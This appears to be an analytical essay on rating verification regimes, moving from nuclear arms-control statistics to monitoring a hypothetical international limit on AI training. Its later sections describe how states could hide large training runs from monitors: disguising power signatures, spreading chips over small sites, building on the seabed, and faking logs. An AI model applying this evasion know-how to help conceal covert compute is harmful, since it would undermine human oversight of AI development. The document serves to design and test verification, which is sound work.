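*Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* (Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, developed at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, one of the same four laboratories. It combines an initial level of trust in the treaty partner with data from each part of the monitoring system and the uncertainty in each part. This gives analysts a level of confidence in a conclusion about compliance, which they can update as inspections continue. A simulation generates plausible inspection data so that analysts can compare monitoring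 systems before anyone builds them.

Huckett and colleagues keep this statistical confidence separate from the State Department's confidence assessments. Statistical confidence depends partly on a government's initial trust, so it can't replace the two error rates, which governments could accept even if their initial trust differed.

Warhead verification still has no common measure for comparing one technology with another, like "miles per gallon" for cars, according to *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment* (Bonin, Uribe and colleagues, 2020). The paper treats IAEA safeguards as an exception, since people who disagree about the agency's targets can at least argue about them in the same terms. Bonin and colleagues want several countries to develop measures together, since a government is unlikely to trust one that its rival designed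 alone.

### What 59 successful trials establish

The error rates of an instrument have to come from somewhere, and the usual source is a series of trials. Gilliam, Leigh and colleagues (2009), in *Pass-Fail Testing*, a paper from the American standards institute NIST, explain how many trials are enough. If a detector finds the target every time, the number needed is

n = log(1 − C) ÷ log(P), rounded up

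where P is the detection probability to be shown and C is the statistical confidence level. For 95% detection with 95% confidence, n is 59. A detector whose true detection probability was exactly 95% would find all 59 targets only 4.8% of the time, and a worse detector would do so even less often. A perfect score is therefore good evidence that the detector is at least that good.

Smaller trials can make a detector seem more reliable than the evidence shows. Gilliam and colleagues show that if a detector finds 29 of 30 targets, a 97% success rate, we can be only 44% confident that its true detection rate is above 95%. We can be 95% confident only that the rate is above 85%.

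The same formula works for false alarms, with P as the chance that an innocent object causes no alarm. To show a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, testers must test 59 innocent objects without an alarm. A limit of 1% takes 299 objects, and a limit of one in 1,000 takes 2,995. The detection and false-alarm trials must use the same threshold. Otherwise a manufacturer could pass the detection trials with a very sensitive setting and the false-alarm trials with a very insensitive one.

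A trial can also be wrong in two ways, by passing a poor detector or failing a good one. If a trial with 59 targets allows no misses, a detector that finds only 90% of targets would pass about once in 500 attempts, but one that finds 99% would fail 45% of the time. With 93 targets, testers can allow one miss and still show 95% detection with 95% confidence.

Gilliam and colleagues assume that the trials are independent and that the detection probability stays the same. Both assumptions may fail if fifty-nine measurements of the same object on one afternoon are used to estimate detection probability for the wider range of objects and weather that inspectors will meet.

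### Trials against someone who wants to hide

A host that wants to conceal something can deliberately violate the assumption that detection probability is constant. Suppose that testers try the warhead instrument for two hours on equal numbers of Objects A, B and C, and it detects about 67% of them. A host that knows the instrument's weaknesses will offer only Object B, which it detects 21% of the time. More trials on the same mixture would make the 67% estimate more precise, but it would still overstate the chance of detecting what this host offers.

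Lathrop made the same point about nuclear plants in 1981, arguing that a rating must assume that the thief will react to the safeguards and choose the route where they are weakest. Lathrop suggested spending each additional inspection dollar on the route most attractive to the thief, until all the routes are about equally unattractive. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for warheads. They think ordinary statistics may be enough for honest mistakes, which are partly random, but rating a system against deliberate cheating requires game theory.

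Testers can make their trials more realistic by asking an independent team with full knowledge of the equipment to design the fakes. Before the IAEA approves its own equipment, its staff or outside experts similarly look for ways to defeat it. This can reveal a weakness in time to fix it, but finding none doesn't establish a detection probability. If a team invents ten disguises and the instrument detects each of them in 59 trials out of 59, the testers have good evidence that it detects each of those ten at least 95% of the time. They have no statistical basis for applying that figure to an eleventh disguise, which a government with several years and a weapons laboratory might well find.

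False-alarm rates are easier to establish than detection probabilities because an honest host wants the test to succeed and can supply real warheads in their real containers. Testers can then measure them under the conditions that inspectors will face. A new instrument's rating may therefore combine a well-tested false-alarm rate with a detection probability that holds only for the cheating methods testers have thought to try.

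## What could monitoring of AI development detect, and how often would it be wrong?

Monitors of an agreement that limited AI training would have to find undeclared data centres and check what the declared ones were computing. In 2026 researchers published error rates for several ways of checking declared data centres, though mostly from simulations or tests on single chips. There are hardly any measurements of how often a search for undeclared data centres would miss one or raise a false alarm.

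Both jobs are hard partly because AI chips have more than one use. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers over many steps, and a large run can keep thousands of chips busy for months. Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Most chips that do one can also do the other, so a hall full of busy chips may be doing only legal work.

### Finding a data centre from above

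Large data centres are easy to see but harder to recognise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what an analyst looks for: a very large hall with a flat, pale roof, rows of backup generators, cooling units with visible fans, and an electrical substation. If a hall of that size has only lorries and loading bays around it, it is probably a warehouse. A nearby substation may serve another building.

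The study used two sites whose locations were already public. On 21 April 2025, the builder of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations, and the steel still looked incomplete in August. At the Colossus site in Memphis, run by Elon Musk's xAI, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines when the company's permits covered 15. Images can therefore expose a false statement about a known site, but these two cases don't show how often monitoring would miss a violation or raise a false alarm. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that finding a large data centre at an unknown location may not be feasible, because the buildings can look too generic. Smaller data centres can occupy existing buildings and have no distinctive visible features.

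Warehouses, factories and ordinary data centres also far outnumber hidden AI sites. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts check 100,000 large buildings and five of them hide an AI data centre. If the analysts recognise 80% of the hidden sites and wrongly flag 1% of the other buildings, they will have four true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.004%.

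Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes closest to a measured result. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a public database of AI data centres. It estimates that on 3 December 2026 the database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% chance that the true share was between 30% and 79%. This share is not a detection probability, because Epoch AI often learns of a site from company announcements, news reports or building permits, which a state hiding a data centre would try to suppress. Epoch AI also prioritises large sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so some of the missing 54% is capacity it never tried to find. It gives no false-alarm rate.

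Satellite images are more useful for checking the size of a declared site. Epoch AI estimates how much power a site's computers use, often by counting its cooling units, and believes 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. We can calculate both error rates if we assume the errors have a log-normal distribution, as in the yield estimates for nuclear tests. Suppose a party declares a 100-megawatt site and any estimate above 140 megawatts triggers an alarm. An honest declaration would trigger an alarm 10% of the time, and a site with twice the declared power would trigger one 91% of the time.

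Those rates are probably optimistic. Epoch AI checked its cooling model against some of the same data it had used to adjust the model, and the sites were not trying to hide their cooling units. Its researchers once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building because they mistook one type of cooling equipment for another.

Thermal images might help, since a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can show details as small as 3.5 metres across. The Federation of American Scientists left thermal imaging to later research, and its rates of missed detections and false alarms for this use seem to be unknown. Factories and ordinary data centres also give off heat, so they could cause false alarms. Electricity records have a similar weakness, because an aluminium smelter or a cryptocurrency mine may use as much power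 as an AI site. A site with its own turbines may also be missing from the grid's records.

### A data centre on the seabed

A state could try to avoid detection by satellite by building under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster about 35 metres deep that has the computing capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and draws 150 to 200 megawatts.

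Researchers found that heat from an underwater data centre would rarely be detectable at the surface. In most open coastal water, currents would spread the heat so widely that the surface would warm by less than its natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. The data centre's electrical equipment would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating microphone might pick this up from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But ships' generators, offshore platforms, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so a detector sensitive enough to pick up the data centre would raise many false alarms along a busy coast.

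Construction would be much easier to notice, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables such a site would need. Repairs might also reveal the site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, and many common repairs require someone to unplug or clean a part by hand.

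Teague and colleagues made order-of-magnitude estimates, not measurements, and they do not give a miss rate or a false-alarm rate. They conclude that a cheating state would be more likely to build underground or inside an ordinary-looking industrial building than on the seabed. Monitors would have a fairly good chance of noticing a seabed site during construction but perhaps a very poor chance a year later, so they could easily miss one that was finished before the agreement took effect.

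### Following chips, suppliers and insiders

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so monitors could track the chips from the factory. Searching for buildings is also becoming less useful, because better methods of distributed training could let many small sites do the work of a large one. The *Summary* of the report by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and Thiergart work, adds that many data centres do no AI training.

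*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes chip accounting as a confidential hardware list that each data centre would submit to an international body, much as nuclear plants list their material for the IAEA. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no such body exists. For the same reason, nobody can have measured in practice how often this accounting would miss violations or raise false alarms.

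Inspectors can count chips, so chips are easier to account for than plutonium in pipes. But even honest records contain mistakes, because chips break, change owners, sit in storage and sometimes disappear through ordinary theft or smuggling. If a country has five million AI chips and its records are wrong about 0.1% of them, 5,000 chips will be unaccounted for, as many as at a site that Scher and Thiergart fear could join a secret distributed training run. Suppliers' records of sales of chips, transformers and cooling equipment could narrow the search, but a large order might come from an honest company that wants to keep its plans private.

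Employees may know about a hidden site that leaves no trace in any record. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call the effectiveness of such programmes unclear because it depends on how many people take part in the violation and how loyal they are.

In an example with invented numbers, 200 people work at a hidden site and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year. The chance of at least one report is then 87%. A state could make that chance far lower by choosing loyal staff. Employees at honest sites may also make false reports, because they misunderstand a secret but legal project or hold a grudge. If 2,000 people work at such sites and each has an independent 0.1% chance of making a false report in that year, the chance of at least one false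 alarm is 86%. How often employees make either kind of report seems not to have been measured.

### Re-running reported work

Inspectors can check a declared data centre most directly by repeating some of its work. The operator logs what its chips did and saves copies of the model at intervals. Inspectors choose segments of the log at random, rerun the calculation from one saved copy to the next, and compare their result with the operator's. If the operator trained a model while claiming to do something else, the results should not match.

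The model and its training data may be extremely valuable, so the operator will not simply hand them over. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose that the operator first give inspectors a short code calculated from the data. The code doesn't reveal the data, but it lets the operator prove later that the data hasn't changed. Inspectors would then re-run the work in a neutral data centre that both sides had inspected. Scher and Thiergart say such shared infrastructure would be hard to achieve.

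An honest re-run may not match exactly, because computers store most numbers with limited precision and the order of an addition can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps only four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001 after rounding. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change with the model of chip, the software or the number of requests it is handling. In training, these small differences carry over into later steps. In inference, one of them may change a word of an answer, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

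Some work is also random by design. A chatbot, for example, often picks its next word partly by chance. Other work depends on outside data, such as a live web page. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) suggests recording that data and reusing it in the re-run. Inspectors can then check whether the operator's result is consistent with the recorded data, but not whether the data was genuine.

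Inspectors therefore need a tolerance, which acts as the alarm threshold. The scheme in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* runs each segment several times and compares the median difference with the tolerance, so one unusual run cannot decide the result. This reduces random errors, but it would not help much if the inspectors' chips always added numbers in a different order from the operator's. Published error rates for repeating large training runs are hard to find, so neither the detection probability nor the false-alarm rate can be taken as known.

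### What 300 checks can establish

Suppose 1% of the segments in a log are false and inspectors recognise every false segment they check. The chance that 300 random checks miss all of them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the detection probability is about 95%. Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of calculation to decide how many cans of plutonium to open.

Suppose an honest segment fails a check 0.1% of the time. An operator whose whole log is true then has a 26% chance of at least one false alarm in the same 300 checks. Limiting that chance to 5% requires a false-alarm rate of no more than about 0.017% per check, or one in nearly 6,000. Showing with 95% confidence that a method is that reliable would require testing about 17,500 honest segments without a failure.

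The number of checks depends on how much of the log a cheat has to falsify:

| Share of the log that is false | Checks needed for 95% detection | Chance of a false alarm for an honest operator, at 0.1% per check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 6% |
| 1% | 300 | 26% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 95% |

In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a secret training run on 5,000 of them would make up 5% of the work, which sampling would catch quite easily. A run on 100 chips would make up only 0.1%, and using this rule to look for it would almost guarantee a false accusation of an honest operator. Whether sampling works therefore depends on what the parties count as a significant violation.

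They can also respond less strongly to a single failure. If inspectors raise an alarm only after two segments fail, the chance of a false alarm in 300 checks falls from 26% to about 4%. The chance of an alarm when 1% of the log is false also falls, from 96% to 84%. (The 96% is slightly above the earlier figure because an honest segment in a false log may fail too.)

If inspectors recognise only half of the false segments they check, 300 checks give a 78% chance of detection, and a 95% chance requires 598. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data an operator has designed to deceive a partial re-run is an open problem. Re-running also cannot reveal work that the operator left out of the log, so to detect that work inspectors need evidence of what the chips were doing at the time.

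### Reading the network

Chips that train a large model together must exchange a lot of data, while a chip answering users' questions needs only a much smaller connection to the outside. Inspectors could install devices called network taps to copy or summarise the traffic between chips, then compare it with the operator's log. Moving a large model between sites or backing up files also causes heavy traffic, so inspectors who relied on volume alone could mistake these activities for training.

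Baker and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to confirm from this traffic that a group of chips ran only the declared work. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes an AI verification workshop where about 40 participants were still planning small demonstrations of network taps using off-the-shelf parts. It seems nobody has measured either error rate yet.

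Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the traffic instead. Inspectors might let chips communicate freely within groups of 128 but give each group only a narrow connection to the outside, wide enough for text but too narrow for efficient large-scale training. This would make a violation harder to commit, and inspectors would check a physical connection rather than interpret the traffic.

### Recognising training from its power use

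Training has a rhythm. At each step the chips calculate, then exchange results and update the model, so their power use rises and falls. In a large run this happens about once a second. Four studies from 2026 tested whether an outsider could recognise the pattern:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the readings of power, temperature and activity that Nvidia's chips already produce.
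- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one chip.
- Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole data centre.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a probe on one chip to look for anything that differed from its declared work.

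| Study | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.9% of training runs | 3.06% of other runs |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% of recordings put in the right class (training, inference or non-AI work) | Included in the 97% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | At least 96% of five-minute periods of undisguised training | 1% of five-minute periods |
| Kimpson | All 188 hidden bursts of training | One in 8.8 hours |

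Both error rates have therefore been measured for this method. Rahman and Tajdari also report that 97% of their alarms were true, but most of the runs they recorded were training. If only 1% of the runs in a real data centre were forbidden training, only 25% of alarms would be true at the same error rates. The results also hold only if the operator cannot fake the readings, which come from inside chips that the operator controls.

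Disguising training makes it less likely to be detected. Rahman and Tajdari tried 20 kinds of disguise, each time testing the system on a kind it had not seen before. It still recognised at least 90% of the training in 15 of them, but accuracy on the hardest ranged from 43% to 87%. Gargiulo and Kulp, using an outside probe, caught at least 99% of training under three of four disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth, depending on the model.

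They then added a rule that looks for the brief dip in power when a model's weights are updated, which raised the last figure to at least 98%. They set the rule's threshold to cause no new false alarms in their original recordings, so its perfect score on those recordings was guaranteed. It did cause some false alarms when they tested it on other recordings. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69%.

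### From five minutes to a day

At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period, a data centre that never trained anything would have a 94% chance of causing at least one false alarm on any given day, if the errors were independent. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive periods and raised an alarm only when the total was strong enough. In 2,000 simulated days of honest operation, this method produced three false alarms.

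Waiting also helped detect disguised training. The most effective disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the combined test still caught at least 87% of such runs within a day, which is fast enough if a forbidden run takes three months. In small experiments, a model trained under that disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality.

These figures all come from a simulation. The researchers designed the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real measurements. The false-alarm rate will be right only if an honest data centre behaves like the simulated one. Kimpson and colleagues list several innocent activities with a regular rhythm, including the processing of long prompts, large batches of model tests and the chips' own power controls. Such patterns may persist for weeks, so an honest site could fail the test day after day,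 and combining more evidence would make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Comparing a chip with its declaration

Kimpson's method doesn't need examples of training. It first records the chip's current while the chip is idle and while it does the work its operator has declared. It then raises an alarm whenever the current differs from those recordings. The alarm typically came three seconds after hidden training began.

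If the trials were independent, catching all 188 bursts would show with 95% confidence that the detection probability is at least 98%. But the bursts all came from one day, one chip, one small model and one kind of disguise, so the result is much weaker evidence about detection in a data centre full of large models.

The false-alarm figure is even weaker. The chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and ran declared inference for only 0.475 hours. The lack of false alarms during that inference shows only that the true rate is probably below 6.3 an hour. Kimpson would have needed three days of inference without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one a day. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be far too many if 100,000 chips each had a monitor, because inspectors would receive more than 11,000 an hour.

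This system can also raise an alarm when no training is taking place. Ordinary scientific calculations kept it in alarm 99.8% of the time. Those alarms would be correct under an agreement that required operators to declare all their work, but false under one that banned only large training runs.

The recordings of permitted work need careful supervision. Kimpson found that if one kind of declared work was missing from them, the monitor could raise alarms almost constantly, which would at least show that something was wrong. If the recordings included training, the monitor could stop detecting training and raise no alarm. A lack of alarms is therefore weak evidence of compliance unless inspectors regularly run known training to test whether the monitor detects it. The test runs must also resemble the training a cheat would hide, because a monitor that misses some training can still detect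 obvious cases.

Clearing an innocent operator can also be difficult. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that a developer who doesn't want to show inspectors the secret program that caused an alarm could instead give them a different, harmless program that causes the same alarm. This would show that the alarm can be false, but not that it was false in this case.

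### How much computation, and of what kind?

To enforce a compute threshold, inspectors would need to know how much computation took place as well as recognise training, since smaller training runs would remain legal. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, calculates the most hidden computation that could fit within a given record of power use. This limit is loose by itself because an operator can overstate how much electricity its declared work used. Kimpson reports that the limit becomes much tighter once inspectors can re-run the declared work and measure how much power it needs. Because the method gives an upper limit on hidden computation, it has no detection probability or false-alarm rate until the parties choose what level should trigger an alarm.

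### What the main reports conclude

The three longest reports on verifying AI agreements mostly assess feasibility, and they broadly agree that the technology isn't ready. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about computation in data centres are not verifiable today but would be after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around chip-based and sensor-based checks until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they examined need years of development, but they are the most hopeful about an early agreement because they think inspectors with generous access to data centres could often replace the missing technology.

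The reports differ more about whistleblowers and interviews. Scher and Thiergart expect them to work well. Baker and colleagues value them mainly because they need little preparation. Harack and colleagues doubt that an agreement could depend on them alone. All three views are judgements, not based on measured error rates.

The two reports also make different assumptions about size. Baker and colleagues consider violations that use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that a state could spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so monitors would have to cover those too. The sampling table shows that smaller violations need more checks and bring more false alarms, so a method that is good enough for the violations Baker and colleagues consider could fail under Harack and colleagues' assumptions.

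The agreement between the reports is weaker evidence than it looks, because their authors overlap. Miles Brundage co-wrote the Baker and Harack reports, and Aaron Scher co-wrote the Harack report and his own with Thiergart. Baker and Kulp also each worked on one of the 2026 power studies.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying a chip's work from its power use would probably be difficult against a determined state, but might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to samples of the declared work. Kimpson's later results, for one chip, support the view that classification is feasible with such samples. The difficulty against a determined state remains untested, because the operator in that experiment never adapted its disguises to the monitor, as a state with months to prepare surely would.

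## How could the monitoring of an AI agreement be rated?

A rating has to start from one agreement, because the published error rates for AI monitoring each assume a different violation and can't simply be added up. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) suggests a suitable agreement, in which the United States and China would have to declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation and allow monitoring of it. Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, thinks two rivals might value warning of each other's progress even if neither would accept a cap.

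### What the parties would have to specify

The parties must first decide which violation they want to catch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Four of them would ban training runs above a limit that ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Monitoring that works well at the highest limit could be useless at the lowest, where a violation can be a thousand times smaller.

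Suppose the agreement limits training to 10²⁶ operations, and one party secretly trains a model using slightly more than that on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The chips are all at one site that draws about 10 megawatts.

The rating also needs a deadline. Daley points out that detecting a run after the state has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning. This run would take about 146 days at the H100 working speed assumed in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). If the limit were 10²⁵, a violation on the same chips would take 15 days.

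The parties must also state how hard they expect a violator to try to hide. In this example, the violator uses an ordinary-looking industrial building, conceals the cooling equipment and buys chips through front companies, but doesn't build underground or split the run between sites.

Some commitments are too vague to rate. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Nobody can estimate the chance of detecting a violation until the two governments say what would count as one.

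### One hidden site among 500

Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with capacity above 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten give the same study's range as 335 to 1,325.

Suppose one of 500 candidate sites hides the forbidden run. Monitors first screen all the sites remotely, using satellites and any power records they can get, and then inspect the suspicious ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) divides the IAEA's search for secret nuclear sites into the same two steps, and notes that the agency relies heavily on intelligence tips for the first step.

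With invented error rates, screening flags the hidden site 80% of the time and each innocent site 5% of the time. Inspectors recognise the forbidden run 90% of the time, and wrongly report one at 1% of the innocent sites they visit. One round of checks then gives these results:

- The chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%.
- Inspectors visit 499 × 0.05, or about 25, innocent sites.
- They make 25 × 0.01, or 0.25, false accusations on average.

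The parties would need at least 2.5 rounds a year to fit one into any 146-day run. If the errors in each round are independent, that means about 62 inspections of innocent sites and 0.6 false accusations a year. The numbers would be lower if inspectors skipped recently cleared sites, but a violator could then move into one.

Whether to believe an accusation depends on the prior probability that a hidden site exists. McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety. An American official who agrees might start from a prior of 30%, while one who thinks China wants the agreement for its own safety might start from 1%. The first official would expect 46% of accusations to be true, and the second would expect 3%. With a prior of 10%, the share would be 22%.

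A second inspection before any accusation would raise these shares substantially. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, the share of accusations that are true would rise from 22% to 96% at a prior of 10%, while the detection probability would fall only from 72% to 65%.

### Which input matters most?

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the results for a single round.

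| Change | Detection | Innocent sites inspected | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 25 | 0.25 |
| Screening detects 40%, not 80% | 36% | 25 | 0.25 |
| Inspection detects 70%, not 90% | 56% | 25 | 0.25 |
| Screening has 20% false alarms, not 5% | 72% | 100 | 1.0 |
| Inspection has 5% false alarms, not 1% | 72% | 25 | 1.25 |
| There are 1,325 candidate sites, not 500 | 72% | 66 | 0.66 |
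| The hidden site has a 50% chance of not being on the list | 36% | 25 | 0.25 |

The probability of detection is the product of three probabilities: that the hidden site is on the list, that screening flags it, and that inspectors recognise the run. Halving any of them halves the result, so the least certain one matters most. Inspectors who can enter a building will probably notice 10,000 AI chips, even if they can't easily tell what the chips are doing. The chance that a well-hidden site is on the list and is flagged could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1.

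Chip records give some idea of how much could be missing from the list. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is about 100 times the 10,000 that the violator in this example needs.

The inspectors' own error rate is the biggest worry for false accusations. A rate of 1% would be hard to distinguish from 3% in a small trial, but the higher rate would lead to three times as many false accusations. The two steps may also wrongly flag the same sites. For example, a secret but legal military data centre could look suspicious from above, and its operators could then refuse to show inspectors their work.

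Repeating the whole round within the 146 days would raise detection to 92% if all the errors were independent. If the second screening missed every well-hidden site that the first one missed, detection would rise only to 79%.

### Finding the numbers without a record of cheating

Nobody has a list of past violations of an AI agreement from which to calculate these rates. False-alarm rates are easier to estimate than detection probabilities because innocent sites are plentiful. Each government could screen 200 large buildings on its own territory that it knows are innocent, using only the kinds of evidence it would have about the other country. If screening flagged ten of them, the estimated false-alarm rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4% to 9%. Buildings in the other country may look different, so the two governments would learn more by exchanging lists of innocent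 buildings and screening each other's.

Measuring a detection rate requires someone to play the violator. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for red-team exercises, in which a team looks for ways around the monitoring. A government could choose ten new data centres, keep their permits and announcements from its analysts, disguise the buildings as well as it could and see how many the analysts found. If they found eight, the estimated detection rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%. As with trials of warhead detectors, the result would apply only to the disguises the government had tried.

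Other hidden users of electricity can provide evidence. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, according to Parshall, who estimates that each used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 AI chips with their cooling. The power company compared the electricity entering parts of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by over 80%. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give a detection probability, because some growers may have stopped for fear of being caught. The company also controlled its own grid, whereas American monitors would rely on Chinese power records.

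Where trials are impossible, the parties have to ask experts. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) warns that simply asking someone for a probability doesn't produce an accurate one. Psychologists try to reduce bias by using a structured interview. Roger Cooke's method also tests experts on questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well. To test experts on AI monitoring, the parties could ask them to predict how many declared data centres analysts will recognise in a set of satellite images.

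Governments could begin some of this work before they have an agreement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) includes verification research among the possible areas. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures. Daley cites the precedent of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. An AI version would need much shorter cycles, which could start as separate national exercises.

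This example of a completed rating uses hypothetical test results. In the tests behind the detection range, red teams found eight of ten hidden sites and inspectors recognised 27 of 30 forbidden runs. In the tests behind the range for false accusations, screening flagged ten of 200 innocent buildings and inspectors wrongly reported three of 300 innocent sites.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
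| Violation | One undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations on 10,000 chips at one site |
| Concealment | Ordinary-looking building with hidden cooling, not underground |
| Deadline | Day 146, when the run ends |
| Detection by the deadline | 72% (33 to 95%) |
| Innocent sites inspected per year | 62 (30 to 112) |
| False accusations per year | 0.6 (0.06 to 3.2) |
| Share of accusations that are true | 3%, 22% or 46%, at priors of 1%, 10% or 30% |
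| Valid for | One year |

The outer figures combine the worst or best end of each trial's confidence interval, so the true values are unlikely to be that extreme if the trials were realistic. The ranges are still very wide, and more trials would narrow them.

### Rating a regime by its easiest evasion path

A violator who knows that monitors are looking for one large site can cheat another way. Edmunds and Strait (1989), working at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, accounted for this when rating missile treaty verification in *A Network Methodology For Evaluation Of Treaty Verification Options*. They mapped every route from the first illegal part to a deployed missile and estimated the violator's chance of getting through each step undetected. They then scored the whole regime by the route that gave the violator the best chance of avoiding detection.

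In the simplest example, the violator can make missile parts by either of two methods, which have a 0.8 and a 0.9 chance of escaping notice. It can assemble them by either of two methods, which have a 0.7 and a 0.6 chance, and must then deploy the missile, which has a 0.9 chance. The violator's best route has a 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9 chance of escaping notice, or 57%, so the regime has a 43% chance of detecting the least detectable violation. Better monitoring of the 0.8 method would not raise that 43%, because the violator would not use that method.

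In a larger example, Edmunds and Strait added checks on everything entering a declared rocket motor plant, and the score again did not change because the violator was already planning to use a secret plant. Combining all the extra measures they considered halved the score for successful evasion.

Instead of using one large site, an evader could spread the chips across many small ones. Parshall calculates that about 130 sites with 16 chips each could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in two years. The United States has about 235,000 businesses and industrial sites that use enough power to hide one of these small sites. Random inspections would need to visit fewer than 3,000 of them a year to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the evader's sites within two years, or about 6,700 a year if the evader chose larger hosts. For comparison, the American workplace safety agency carries out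 about 30,000 inspections a year.

Parshall assumes that inspectors always recognise hidden chips and doesn't estimate false alarms. If inspectors wrongly reported 1% of the innocent sites they visited, 6,700 inspections would lead to 67 false accusations a year. Keeping that to one a year would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.015%.

Edmunds and Strait left out false alarms too, so in their method an added measure could be useless but never harmful. An added measure can be harmful once false alarms are counted. Suppose that monitors have a 72% chance of catching one large site, a 90% chance of catching a run hidden in a declared data centre and a 30% chance of catching a run spread over small sites. The regime's detection score is the lowest of these, 30%. Using more sensitive satellite screening to raise the 72% to 85% would leave the score at 30%, but a complying state would face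 more false alarms, because those from all the measures add up.

The path that is easiest to hide may be too expensive or slow to use. For example, Teague and colleagues expected high costs and long delays for a data centre on the seabed. A strict weakest-path score could therefore depend on a plan that no government would choose. The parties could avoid this by listing the cost and delay of each path beside its detection probability, and agreeing which paths are practical. The list could also record how many people each path would involve. Parshall estimates that 130 small sites would need one or two technicians working full time on repairs, not counting the buildings' owners.

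### Counting measures instead of errors

*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) instead scores 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines the number of verification measures, how deep inspectors' access goes, whether inspections are automatic, how much of a weapon's life they cover, whether the inspectors are independent and what the treaty provides on national technical means. The first two count most by default, but users can change the weights. Miars, Riley and colleagues did this work at a research event run by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre.

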